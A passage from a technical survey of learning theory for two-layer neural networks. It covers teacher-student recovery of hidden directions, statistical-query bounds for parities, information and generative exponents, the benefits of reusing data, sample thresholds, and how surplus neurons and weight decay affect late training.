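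Teachers made of ReLU neurons have a short staircase. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that the sum of two such neurons has leap 2. The student first finds the direction halfway between them, from the linear part of the target, and then the direction that separates them, from the quadratic part.

The same reasoning applies to more neurons if they are perpendicular and have equal output weights. The linear part gives the sum of their directions, and the quadratic part gives the rest of the subspace. But the quadratic part cannot identify the individual neurons, just as it cannot for a quadratic teacher. For the ReLU, only the parts of degree four and above can identify them. A low leap therefore makes the subspace easy to recover, but not necessarily the individual neurons.

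### Statistical queries and parities

The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues applies to one neuron that stays on the sphere and takes small steps. Broader lower bounds mostly rely on statistical queries, a learning model Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. The algorithm chooses a bounded function of the input and the label and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ, but never sees individual examples. A gradient is an average of this kind. Since averaging n examples gives an error of about 1/√n, theorists usually treat a tolerance of τ as equivalent to about 1/τ² examples.

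The classic hard case is a parity, where each input is a string of d values of ±1 and the label is the product of k of them, as in h₂. With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible subsets. About twenty examples are usually enough to identify the right one, because a wrong subset would have to match all twenty labels by chance. Finding it is harder because any two different parities are uncorrelated, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. A guess with two of the three correct positions is therefore no more correlated with the label than a guess with none.

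This makes queries uninformative. A bounded query function's squared correlations with all the parities sum to at most one, so at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation of τ or more with it. If the hidden parity is any of the others, zero is an acceptable answer. At τ = 0.1, an answer of zero rules out at most 100 of the 19,600 subsets, so finding the right one takes nearly 200 queries in the worst case. For a fixed tolerance, the number of queries grows like dᵏ.

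Other algorithms can avoid this limit. A parity is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the subset quickly from slightly more than d examples. It fails if even a few labels are wrong.

SGD seems to behave much more like a query algorithm. Barak and colleagues tested fifteen network designs on parities of k positions out of d, with k from two to four and d at most 30. At one or more learning rates, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k.

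None of a million runs succeeded early, as a random search sometimes would, so the networks were not just searching at random. In the analysis, the weights on the relevant positions grow steadily while the error stays near 50%, much as the overlap grows during the search phase of a single-index target.

For single-index targets, theorists use a weaker model in which every query is the label multiplied by a function of the input. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the lower bound in this model as d^(k/2) samples. Alex Damian and colleagues matched this bound in 2023 by running SGD on a smoothed version of the loss, so plain one-pass SGD is not the best method of this type when k ≥ 3. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, smoothing reduces the number of samples needed from about 10⁸ to about 10⁶.

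### How the noise in SGD differs

The errors in a statistical query can be adversarial, so whenever the true average is smaller than τ, the answer may be zero no matter how often the query is repeated. In SGD, the error is the difference between one example's gradient and the average gradient. This error has mean zero, so a weak signal can build up over many steps. A lower bound for queries therefore does not automatically apply to SGD. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that one would also have to prove that noisy averages are enough to reproduce the training run.

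*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives an example where the query model makes the problem look much harder than it is. The label is a copy of one of the d input values, y = xᵢ, and the task is to find i. For d = 10,000, twenty examples suffice about 99% of the time, and SGD on a simple, sparsely connected network needs only order log d steps. But an algorithm that receives vector-valued averages, such as gradients, with error τ needs at least τ²d/2 queries, so either the number of queries or the implied number of samples must grow as a power of d.

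Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon constructed a more extreme counterexample, an artificial network on which SGD learns parities efficiently because training it amounts to Gaussian elimination.

### Plain SGD as a random walk

Barzilai and Shamir then prove a lower bound for SGD with its actual noise. They do not rescale the weights, and the network can have any number of layers after a linear first one. On example t, the gradient for a first-layer neuron is aₜxₜ, where aₜ is a single number. After T steps with learning rate η, which now includes the factor 1/d, the neuron's weights are

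w_T = w₀ − η Σₜ aₜxₜ.

If the aₜ were constants of order one, this would be a random walk with Gaussian steps. The walk would reach a length of about η√(Td) but favour no direction, so its overlap with v would stay near 1/√d however long it lasted.

In real training, aₜ depends on xₜ, and the signal comes from this dependence. Suppose the population gradient has length at most ψ. Over T steps it moves w along v by at most ηTψ. Dividing by the length of the walk gives an overlap of at most ψ√(T/d), which is below 1/√d while T is less than 1/ψ². For a target with information exponent k, ψ is about d^(−(k−1)/2) near a random start, so the student needs about dᵏ⁻¹ steps. A separate argument gives order d for k = 1. The full bound is therefore d^max(k−1, 1), up to logarithms. Until then, the overlap and the loss stay close to their initial values.

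The argument would fail if a few rare examples dominated the walk. To exclude this, Barzilai and Shamir define a gradient condition number, κ. It is the largest possible squared gradient with respect to the first layer's outputs, divided by the smallest average squared gradient along any one direction in the space of those outputs at any time during training. The bound requires that κ not grow strongly with d. They prove this for single-index targets when the student has two layers, output weights of one and a common activation function such as the ReLU. For deeper networks it remains an assumption. In the artificial network that learns parities, some gradients vanish and κ becomes infinite.

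For two-layer students, the bound holds at any width polynomial in d, so extra neurons do not shorten the search by more than logarithmic factors. The proof uses the correlation loss, −y S(x), under which the neurons do not affect one another's training. It also requires a bounded target, which excludes z³ − 3z but allows z² exp(−z²). The learning rate can be as large as about 1/√d, compared with d^(−k/2) in the analysis of Ben Arous and colleagues. At the larger rate, a single step can move a neuron's weights by nearly their initial length.

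The proof uses one example per step. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of samples. Consistent with this, Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved in 2024, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), that a variant of SGD learns a parity of k positions using on the order of log d steps and batches of about dᵏ⁻¹ examples.

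The random-walk picture applies only while the signal is weak. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) study SGD with one example per step, on bounded, smooth targets, over a number of steps proportional to d. Outside the teacher's subspace, the updates are at first spread equally over all directions, but the neurons soon develop shared components. In their simulations with ReLU students, freezing the neurons' directions outside the subspace lowered the test error.

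### Periodic targets

The bound also covers targets that SGD cannot learn in any polynomial number of steps. One example is y = sin(u · x), where u has length √d. Its information exponent is one, but its linear coefficient is √d exp(−d/2), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for d = 100. The sample counts based on k assume that the link function stays fixed as d grows, but this one oscillates faster as d increases.

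Barzilai and Shamir show that the population gradient is exponentially small unless a neuron already points close to u. For large enough d and a learning rate of at most 1/d, the loss of a two-layer student stays exponentially close to its initial value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. That is only about two billion steps for d = 10,000, but the proof works with any exponent below 1/2 in place of 1/3, and an exponent of 0.49 gives more than 10³⁹ steps. The student fails even if its activation function is the sine, in which case one neuron could match the target exactly.

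Periodic targets are closely related to parities. On inputs of ±1, a parity is the sine of a suitable multiple of the sum of the relevant inputs, possibly with a phase shift. Other algorithms can learn periodic targets efficiently, just as Gaussian elimination learns parities.

The bounds based on the information exponent no longer apply if the algorithm transforms the labels or uses examples more than once. The generative exponent then replaces the information exponent, and for polynomial link functions it is at most two.

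## Reusing data: learning with a number of samples proportional to the dimension

In 10,000 dimensions, a student trained with one-pass SGD needs about 10¹² samples to find the hidden direction of y = He₄(v · x), where He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Most of those samples are needed because of how the algorithm uses the labels. With the squared loss and a student whose output is still close to zero, the gradient on one example is about −y σ′(w · x) x times the output weight. This is linear in y, so averaging over fresh examples can detect only correlations between y itself and functions of x. At a random start that correlation is tiny, because He₄ has no Hermite components of degree one, two or three.

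Squaring every label before training would change the count. The product of two Hermite polynomials is again a sum of Hermite polynomials, and here

He₄(z)² = He₈(z) + 16 He₆(z) + 72 He₄(z) + 96 He₂(z) + 24.

The squared label has a quadratic part with coefficient 96, so its information exponent is two. One-pass SGD on the squared labels would need on the order of d log d samples, about 9 × 10⁴.

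### The generative exponent

In 2024 Alex Damian and colleagues defined the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that can be obtained by applying a function to the label. For He₄ it is two. It cannot be one, because He₄ is even, so any function of the label y is also even in z and has no linear part.

The generative exponent of He₃(z) = z³ − 3z is one. Squaring the label gives He₆ + 9 He₄ + 18 He₂ + 6, which lowers the information exponent from three to two. Cubing the label lowers it to one, because the cubed label correlates with the hidden projection.

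These examples are typical. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) state in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that even link functions usually have generative exponent two and the others usually have one. Higher exponents require finely tuned functions, and a small change to such a function usually lowers the exponent to two or less. The main exception is the parity, whose label takes only two values. Every function of the label is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the label, so transforming the label doesn't help.

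Damian and colleagues also proved that statistical-query algorithms need about d^max(k*/2, 1) samples, where k* is the generative exponent, and found an algorithm that matches this bound (recounted in Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025, *From Information to Generative Exponent*). When k* is one or two, the bound is of order d. But gradient descent uses the labels as they are, so a theory of training has to explain where a transformation of the labels would come from.

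### A second step on the same examples

A second gradient step on the same examples transforms the labels implicitly, as in the two-step analysis of Moniri and Hassani. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) call this mechanism "hidden progress" in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. The first step shifts a neuron's input w · xᵢ by an amount that depends on the example's label yᵢ, even if w gains no overlap with v. The factor σ′(w · xᵢ) in the second step then depends on yᵢ, and expanding it in powers of yᵢ gives gradient terms in yᵢ²xᵢ, yᵢ³xᵢ and so on. For He₃, the cubic term points along v.

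Dandi and colleagues proved that, with n proportional to d, two steps are enough for weak recovery of every direction that correlates linearly with some polynomial of the label. The theorem requires a smooth activation function and suitable step sizes. This result refuted a conjecture that reuse could reduce the sample count only to about d^(k/2) for a target of leap k greater than two. In simulations with a single ReLU neuron, 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, two steps on one batch produced a clear overlap for the target He₃, while training on a fresh batch at every step produced none.

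Neither method made progress on He₄, and Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps can help with an even target. The same obstacle arises for a teacher with two perpendicular neurons, T(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂). Exchanging x₁ and x₂ leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with x₁ − x₂, and the number of steps the student needs to recover the whole subspace grows with d.

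### The learning rate chooses the exponent

Also in 2024, Jason Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu analysed SGD that uses each example for two consecutive steps and then discards it. For polynomial single-index targets, about d samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Tsiolis and colleagues showed that this depends on the size of the first of the two steps. If that step has learning rate η, it shifts the neuron's input on the example by about ηd · y, so the term in yⁱ enters the second step with a factor of (ηd)^(i−1). A signal that is ten times weaker takes a hundred times as many samples to detect, which leads to a sample count of

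min over i of (ηd)^(−2(i−1)) d^max(pᵢ − 1, 1),

up to logarithms, where pᵢ is the information exponent of the label raised to the power i. The formula applies when ηd is at most of order one, the activation is a polynomial of high enough degree and the relevant coefficients are positive. A suitably randomised activation function meets the last condition with a fixed positive probability.

For He₃ the exponents p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 3, 2 and 1. In 10,000 dimensions the formula gives these orders of magnitude:

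| Size of first step, ηd | Samples needed | Power of the label that dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | second or third |
| 0.1 | 10⁶ | second |
| 0.01 | 10⁸ | first or second |
| 0.001 | 10⁸ | first |

At a small enough step the student uses every example twice and still needs as many samples as one-pass SGD.

Tsiolis and colleagues obtain a similar effect by training the two layers in turn. On each example, the algorithm first adds a multiple of y to the output weight. It then multiplies the new weight by y in the first-layer gradient, which therefore contains a y² term. For He₃, this also reduces the number of samples needed from about d² to about d, if the output weight's learning rate is large enough.

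The effect of many tiny steps that reuse the whole training set is less clear. Tsiolis and colleagues note that the best known guarantees for gradient flow on the full data still depend on the information exponent, and take this as a sign that large steps matter. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on the training loss to benefit from reuse as well. Neither paper proves its view, but the second is plausible because many small steps on one example can add up to a large shift, which the two-step formula does not account for.

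### Near-linear samples for polynomial targets

These results concern either a single direction or a fixed number of steps. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow training until the test error is small, for polynomial targets that depend on r hidden directions, with r and the degree fixed. Training requires d samples times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d.

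In their analysis the loss function transforms the labels. The student's neurons start very small and in pairs with opposite output weights, so the output begins at zero. The activation function is approximately quadratic near zero, which makes σ′(w · x) about w · x. The gradient for a neuron with output weight a is then close to aΣ̂w, where

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(0, yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

and ℓ′(0, y) is the slope of the loss at output zero. For the squared loss this slope is proportional to −y. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, it is −y cut off at a fixed size, and cutting off is a nonlinear transformation.

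Zhang and colleagues choose a weight decay that exactly cancels the old weights at each step, so the new w is a multiple of Σ̂w and training is power iteration on Σ̂. With unlimited data, Σ̂ would have at most r non-zero eigenvalues, with eigenvectors in the teacher's subspace. We scale the largest eigenvalue to one and write 1/κ for the smallest non-zero one. With n samples, Σ̂ has an error of about √(d/n) spread over all directions.

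A random starting vector has a component of about 1/√d along each hidden direction. After T steps, the smallest of these components is about κ^(−T)/√d and the noise is about (d/n)^(T/2), so the component exceeds the noise once n is above κ² d^(1 + 1/T). A single step requires order d² samples, as in the one-step analysis of Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, and each further step lowers the exponent of d.

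Training for too long causes a different failure. Power iteration amplifies the direction with the largest eigenvalue most, so all the neurons gradually turn towards it and the weakest direction fades. Small errors in the strong eigenvectors then outweigh the weakest direction unless n is above about d log d · T² κ^(2T). Training of the first layer therefore has to stop at an intermediate time, of order √(log d / log κ).

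The two requirements conflict noticeably at ordinary dimensions. For d = 10,000 and κ = 2, ignoring constants, they are:

| First-layer steps T | Samples to beat the noise | Samples to keep the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁶ | 6 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 9 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁸ |

The best choice is two steps, with roughly 600 samples per dimension. At the intermediate time the theorem uses, the bound grows as d^(1 + 2√(log κ / log d)), up to logarithmic factors. With κ = 2, the exponent falls below 1.1 only when d exceeds 10¹²⁰. The bound is therefore near-linear only for very large d, though it may be far from tight.

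After training the first layer, the algorithm draws new random biases and trains only the output weights on a second set of examples. The first stage recovers the subspace and the second recovers the function, but individual neurons need not match anything in the teacher.

The theorem requires that the two layers be trained separately and that each hidden direction contribute to the quadratic part of the transformed label with the same sign, so that Σ̂ reveals the whole subspace at once. This excludes targets with a generative staircase, in which some directions become visible only after the student has found others. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their method extends to such targets. They believe that training both layers together finds a good stopping time automatically, but they have not proved it.

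The choice of loss matters because of the condition on the quadratic part. Zhang and colleagues trained four neurons with a cosine activation on the sum of He₄(x₁) and He₄(x₂), suitably scaled, in 200, 300 and 500 dimensions. With the squared loss, the best overlap between any neuron and a true direction stayed near zero even at 80 samples per dimension. With the Huber loss, it rose from near zero to near one at around 20 samples per dimension. The squared loss does not transform the label, which has no quadratic part of its own.

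### Three thresholds

Once the number of samples n is proportional to the dimension d, the question is how large the ratio δ = n/d must be. For an even link function, three thresholds matter. Below the information-theoretic threshold, no method achieves weak recovery, however long it runs. Above the algorithmic threshold, an efficient method achieves it, and theorists conjecture that no efficient method can do so below that threshold. The network threshold is the value of δ at which gradient descent on a given network begins to succeed. If the link is not even, the first two thresholds are usually zero, because for some function f the average of f(yᵢ)xᵢ has a positive overlap with v at any δ > 0.

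*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) compares the three for noiseless phase retrieval, where y = (v · x)². The student is one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth variant of the ReLU, trained with the Huber loss.

| Threshold | What succeeds above it | Samples per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic | some estimator, at any cost | 0.5 |
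| Algorithmic | a fast spectral method | 0.5 |
| Network | gradient descent on one GeLU neuron | about 6.0 |

They tested the prediction of 6.0 in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions, with 60 trials at each sample size and up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the full training set. A trial counted as a success if the final overlap was at least 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around the predicted value. The experiments also matched the prediction of 3.6 for a different activation function, which is quadratic near zero and flat far away.

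The value 0.5 comes from a short calculation. Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, give a general formula for the algorithmic threshold. With one hidden direction and an even link function it reduces to

1/δ = E[(E[z² | y] − 1)²],

where z = v · x and the inner average is over the values of z compatible with the label. When y = z², the label determines z² exactly, so the right-hand side is the average of (z² − 1)², which is 2. For He₄ the threshold is higher, because some labels are compatible with more than one value of z².

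The same paper constructs spectral methods that reach the threshold, including for several directions. For phase retrieval, one of them computes the leading eigenvector of Σᵢ (1 − 1/yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ. Examples with labels near zero receive very large negative weights, while those with large labels receive weights of at most one. A label near zero means that v is almost perpendicular to x, which rules out most candidate directions.

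When Montanari and Wang started the GeLU neuron from an optimal spectral estimate instead of a random vector, training succeeded with about a fifth as many samples. Much of the gap between 0.5 and 6.0 therefore comes from the samples needed to find the direction initially.

### How the curvature reveals the direction

Montanari and Wang explain the network threshold through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the loss curves downwards. For a single neuron with output weight one, the Hessian is

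H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with gᵢ = ℓ″σ′(w · xᵢ)² + ℓ′σ″(w · xᵢ),

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the derivatives of the loss on example i with respect to the student's output. This has the same form as the matrix in a spectral method. Training chooses the weights gᵢ, and it generally chooses them less well than the optimal method does.

Most eigenvalues of H fill a continuous band. Because gᵢ depends on the label, the curvature along v differs slightly from that in other directions, but with few samples this difference is too small to separate an eigenvalue from the band. Above a certain δ, one negative eigenvalue separates, and its eigenvector has a positive overlap with v. This is a Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

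The difficult part of the proof is that w depends on the same examples as the Hessian. Montanari and Wang handle this by conditioning on the whole path of gradient descent. Given that path, the data matrix behaves like a fresh Gaussian matrix plus a correction whose rank depends on the number of steps, neurons and hidden directions, but not on d. A correction of fixed rank cannot move the band and can only create isolated eigenvalues, which they calculate exactly.

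The threshold rises as training proceeds. For the GeLU neuron, it is about 4.35 at random initialisation and 5.85 after ten steps, and extrapolating to long times gives 6.05. In these first steps the neuron fits accidental patterns in the training set, which seems to make the hidden direction harder to detect from the curvature.

Montanari and Wang prove two parts of this account. First, after any fixed number of steps, the student's overlap with a hard direction v, meaning one that no function of the label reveals linearly, tends to zero as d grows. Second, the Hessian changes at the calculated thresholds, including the threshold for the long-time limit if the training path converges. They then assume, without proof, that gradient descent follows the negative curvature and finds v after about log d steps, and that it fails when the curvature carries no signal about v. The experiments support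 this, but log d is only about 9 for d = 10,000, so the early and late stages of training overlap. In moderate dimensions the student might therefore succeed below the limiting threshold.

If the account is right, reusing data removes a factor of log d from the number of samples needed. On a quadratic target, one-pass SGD takes about d log d steps and uses a new sample for each, so it needs about d log d samples. Gradient descent on a fixed training set takes about log d steps but reuses the same samples in each, so the number of samples can stay proportional to d.

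### Delayed generalisation

The same analysis predicts a form of grokking, in which the training loss falls early and the test loss falls much later. Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions with 17.5 samples per dimension. At first the training loss fell, while the test loss and the neuron's overlap with the hidden direction hardly improved. After about 80 steps the neuron aligned with that direction and the gap between the two losses closed. Although the neuron had recovered the direction, both losses settled at about 0.6, because a single GeLU neuron cannot represent the target function z² on both sides of zero.

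The delay is longer near the threshold, because the informative eigenvalue is barely separated from the band and the escape along it is slow. In a second set of runs, the turn came after about 300 steps at 10 samples per dimension and about 100 steps at 15. It did not happen at 5 samples per dimension, which is below the threshold. At 50, the student learned quickly and there was little overfitting to undo.

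### What surplus neurons do to the threshold

All these runs used a single neuron. *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2026) studies how the student's width affects when the signal first appears. It considers quadratic networks with M teacher neurons and K student neurons, with M and K fixed as d grows, and calculates when the Hessian at a random start develops an informative eigenvector. The loss divides each squared error by a + y, where a is a positive constant.

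Surplus neurons generally lower this threshold. For very large K, it tends to M(a + 1)/2, which approaches M/2 as a goes to zero. For one teacher neuron, that limit is 0.5, the information-theoretic value. Surplus neurons help because the average output of many random neurons is close to one on every example, which makes the curvature weight in each neuron's block of the Hessian proportional to (1 − y)/(a + y). As a goes to zero, this weight becomes 1/y − 1, which is the optimal spectral weighting with its sign reversed. In a narrow student, random fluctuations in the output add noise to these weights.

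At some values of a, however, adding neurons slightly raises the threshold once the transition has become abrupt, with the overlap jumping from zero to a positive value. In these cases, the signal appears earlier in finite dimensions than the theory predicts, and Annesi and colleagues estimate that the point where the signal vanishes completely always falls as width increases.

Their threshold holds at the random start, not during training. The GeLU neuron shows that the threshold can rise considerably in the first few steps, and how width affects its later value is an open problem. The result also concerns only the first trace of the teacher. Martin and colleagues studied exact recovery of a teacher whose width grows with d, and found that surplus neurons can triple the number of samples needed.

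### Noisy labels

In noiseless phase retrieval the information-theoretic and algorithmic thresholds coincide. Noise can drive them far apart. In their 2026 paper, Defilippis and colleagues consider labels of the form

y = √λ g(v · x) + ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ is the strength of the signal. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β as the smallest power for which the average of g(z)^β (z² − 1) is not zero, in other words the smallest power of the link function that has a quadratic part. It is one for z² and two for He₄, because of the 96 He₂ in its square. Every polynomial of degree below 20 that they cover has an exponent of at most two.

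For even link functions with a finite β, they prove that the information-theoretic threshold grows like 1/λ as λ shrinks, whatever the value of β. The threshold for approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that is optimal among first-order methods, grows like 1/λ^β. The hidden direction first appears in the label raised to the power β, where the signal has size λ^(β/2) and the noise is of order one. The number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of this signal-to-noise ratio.

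For He₄ with λ = 0.01, ignoring constants, a search with unlimited computation needs about 100 samples per dimension, and the efficient algorithm needs about 10,000. In 10,000 dimensions, the efficient algorithm needs about 10⁸ samples. So when labels are noisy, learning a target can take a very large number of samples even if that number is proportional to d.

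## The last phase of training: surplus neurons and reading off the teacher

A student that has found the teacher's subspace, or even reached a low loss, may still have no neurons that match the teacher's one by one. In the simplest ReLU setting, Safran and colleagues showed that a loss of exactly zero forces such a match. Tian (2019), in *Over-parameterization as a Catalyst for Better Generalization of Deep ReLU Network*, proved a similar result without assuming Gaussian inputs. If the gradient is zero at every input in some region, not just on average, then a teacher neuron has a student neuron pointing the same way, provided that the teacher neuron's kink passes through inputs on which some student neuron with a non-zero output weight is active. The proof again uses the fact that the terms belonging to each kink must cancel separately.

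In practice, training only approaches zero loss. Whether the student has surplus neurons affects how close its neurons are to the teacher's at a small positive loss, and how fast they converge.

### Why surplus neurons flatten the minimum

When the teacher neurons are perpendicular and K = M, the loss is strongly convex near a global minimum, meaning that it rises at least quadratically in every direction. Gradient descent then converges exponentially fast. With surplus neurons, the loss is no longer strongly convex there, because several copies of one teacher neuron can share its weight in any proportion without changing the loss.

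Take a teacher with one neuron v of length one and a student with two neurons, all with output weight one. Sharing v between them gives a flat line of minima, which would not slow training by itself if the loss rose quadratically on either side of it. In some directions, though, it rises more slowly. Tilt the two neurons in opposite directions, to

w₁ = v/2 + εu and w₂ = v/2 − εu,

where u has length one and is perpendicular to v. The ε² term that such a tilt produces at a spurious minimum vanishes at a global one. What remains is the error on inputs near the kinks. These inputs have a probability of order ε, and the error on them is also of order ε, so the average squared error is of order ε³. The exact leading term is 8ε³/(3π).

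Gradient flow on half the squared loss then gives

dε/dt = −(2/π)ε², so 1/ε grows by 2/π per unit of time.

The tilt shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³. A student with only one neuron has no second neuron to offset a tilt. Its loss is about half the squared distance between w and v, and falls like exp(−t). The table uses these leading terms to compare the two students from the moment each reaches a loss of 0.001.

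| Loss | Time, one neuron | Time, two neurons | Angle of the two neurons from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0 | 0 | 12° |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 134 | 1.2° |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14 | 1,470 | 0.12° |
| 10⁻¹² | 21 | 14,900 | 0.012° |

A loss of 0.001 is only 0.3% of the variance of the labels, so the slow phase matters little for prediction. It matters more for reading off the teacher, because at that loss both student neurons are still 12 degrees from v. With a finite training set, the tilt stops shrinking once no example lies between the two kinks, which happens at about a hundredth of a degree for 10,000 examples.

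### The inverse-cube law

Xu and Du (2023) proved in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that the 1/t³ rate holds for a one-neuron ReLU teacher and any student with two or more neurons, from a small random initialisation. An earlier local analysis by Mo Zhou, Rong Ge and Chi Jin gave only an upper bound of order 1/t.

In their proof, the neurons begin training by turning towards v while they are still short. They then grow at nearly equal rates until their sum is close to v, and in the last phase their remaining angles to v shrink. For the lower bound, Xu and Du take the component of each student neuron perpendicular to v and sum the distances between these components over all pairs of neurons. This sum shrinks no faster than 1/t, and the loss is at least a constant times its cube. Convergence is therefore slow because the differences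 between student neurons take a long time to disappear.

The slowdown does not occur if the neurons all start out pointing along v or all start out identical. In both cases there are no differences to remove, and the loss falls exponentially. A random initialisation meets either condition with probability zero.

The theorem requires the scale of the initial weights to be below a constant times K^(−4226), which is about 10⁻¹²⁷² for two neurons. Xu and Du did not try to optimise this exponent, and in their experiments the loss approached the 1/t³ rate with an ordinary initial scale of 0.1.

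The exponent depends on the activation function. With a smooth activation, opposite tilts change the output by order ε² on typical inputs, so the loss is of order ε⁴ and the same calculation gives a rate of 1/t². Xu and Du cite experiments that show this rate with the error function as activation, and Xiong and colleagues found the same rate in matrix sensing.

### Wider students that train faster

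*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that seem to contradict this. Among the teacher-student networks, convolutional networks and transformers trained, wider networks converged in fewer steps and had smaller condition numbers. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero curvature at the minimum, and gradient descent takes many steps when it is large.

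Their explanation starts from the same freedom to share weight. Replacing a neuron with m copies that have the same input weights, and dividing its output weight equally among them, leaves the function unchanged. But it multiplies the curvature along the output weights by m and divides the curvature along the input weights by m. If the output and input weights don't interact and have curvatures of 1 and 16, using four copies makes both curvatures 4, and the condition number falls from 16 to 1.

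Splitting does not always help. It works best when the directions of largest and smallest curvature lie along individual weights. Sareen and colleagues found that these directions in trained networks come closer to doing so than random directions do. Their theorem shows that some of the equivalent minima are better conditioned, but not that training reaches them. A second theorem makes it more plausible that training does, by showing that once a network is wide enough, the probability that a random start lies within a given distance of some global minimum grows with the network's width.

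The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Sareen and colleagues count the steps until the loss reaches a fixed value, while the inverse-cube law describes the rate after a very long time. A wide student can reach a loss of 0.001 sooner and still need much longer to reach 10⁻¹². Their condition number also leaves out directions of zero curvature. Copying a neuron with d input weights adds d + 1 such directions, and most of these are the opposite tilts that slow the last phase. Finally, extra width can help only a little when the teacher has one neuron. With larger teachers, a student of the same size often gets stuck, so its fast local convergence doesn't help.

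### Weight decay removes the surplus

The opposite tilts increase the total length of the two student neurons from 1 to about 1 + 2ε². A penalty on length therefore restores a quadratic cost for tilting. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of all weights, has this effect. For one neuron the penalty is

(λ/2)(a² + |w|²), which is at least λ|a||w|,

and the two sides are equal when |a| = |w|. Rescaling a ReLU neuron to make them equal doesn't change its output, so weight decay amounts to a penalty on the sum of the neurons' strengths |a||w|. It also shrinks pairs of neurons that point the same way with opposite output weights. Such pairs cancel each other, so the squared loss gives them no reason to shrink.

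Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, used weight decay to prove recovery of individual neurons. The teacher is a ReLU network whose output weights can have either sign. Its neurons span an r-dimensional subspace, no two of them are nearly parallel, and the quadratic part of its output involves every direction of that subspace. The student has a skip connection, and the algorithm first subtracts the constant and linear parts of the labels. Training then has three stages:

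1. One large gradient step moves all the student's neurons into the teacher's subspace. If there are enough of them, each teacher neuron then has a student neuron within a small angle ε₀.
2. With the directions fixed, a convex optimisation adjusts the strengths, using a penalty on their sum. Most of the strength ends up near the teacher's directions.
3. Gradient descent trains both layers with weight decay, which the algorithm halves each time training has converged.

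As the penalty weight λ tends to zero, the student's loss does too, and every student neuron either aligns with a teacher neuron, up to sign, or vanishes. The penalty has to shrink to zero because it makes the neurons slightly too weak.

The proof needs a way to infer the positions of the neurons from the loss, and it uses a dual certificate. This is a function p(x) for which

η(w) = E[p(x) σ(w · x)], with w of length one,

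equals +1 or −1 at each teacher neuron, matching the sign of its output weight, and is at most 1 − ρδ² in absolute value at an angle δ from the nearest teacher neuron. Here ρ is a positive constant, and σ is the ReLU without its constant and linear parts. The average of p(x)T(x) is then the total strength of the teacher. The average of p(x)S(x) is at most the total strength of the student minus ρ times the sum of |aₖ||wₖ|δₖ² over its neurons. The two averages can differ by at most a constant times √L. So if the student's total strength is no greater than the teacher's,

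Σₖ |aₖ||wₖ|δₖ² ≤ constant × √L.

A low loss therefore implies neuron recovery as long as the total strength is limited. A lazy student can have a low loss without recovery because the strengths of its many neurons add up to far more than the teacher's. No certificate exists for the square activation, since the turned pair from the first example has zero loss and the same total strength as the teacher.

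The first stage needs about (1/ε₀)^r neurons, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For ε₀ = 0.1 and r = 10, that is on the order of ten billion. But ε₀ depends only on the teacher, not on the target accuracy. If training stopped adjusting the directions after the first step, the width would have to grow as (1/ε)^r to reach an error of ε. The last stage by itself needs no more neurons than the teacher has, if it starts close enough to the optimum.

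Zhou and Ge use the second stage because they have no proof that training both layers together leads from the first step to the neighbourhood of the teacher, which they regard as an open problem. They also work with the population loss and mention only that a polynomial number of samples would suffice. The 2025 paper *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* avoids the staged algorithm for another class of teachers. It proves that under one-pass SGD, particular student neurons converge to particular teacher neurons in both direction and length.

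### An earlier guarantee with exponential width

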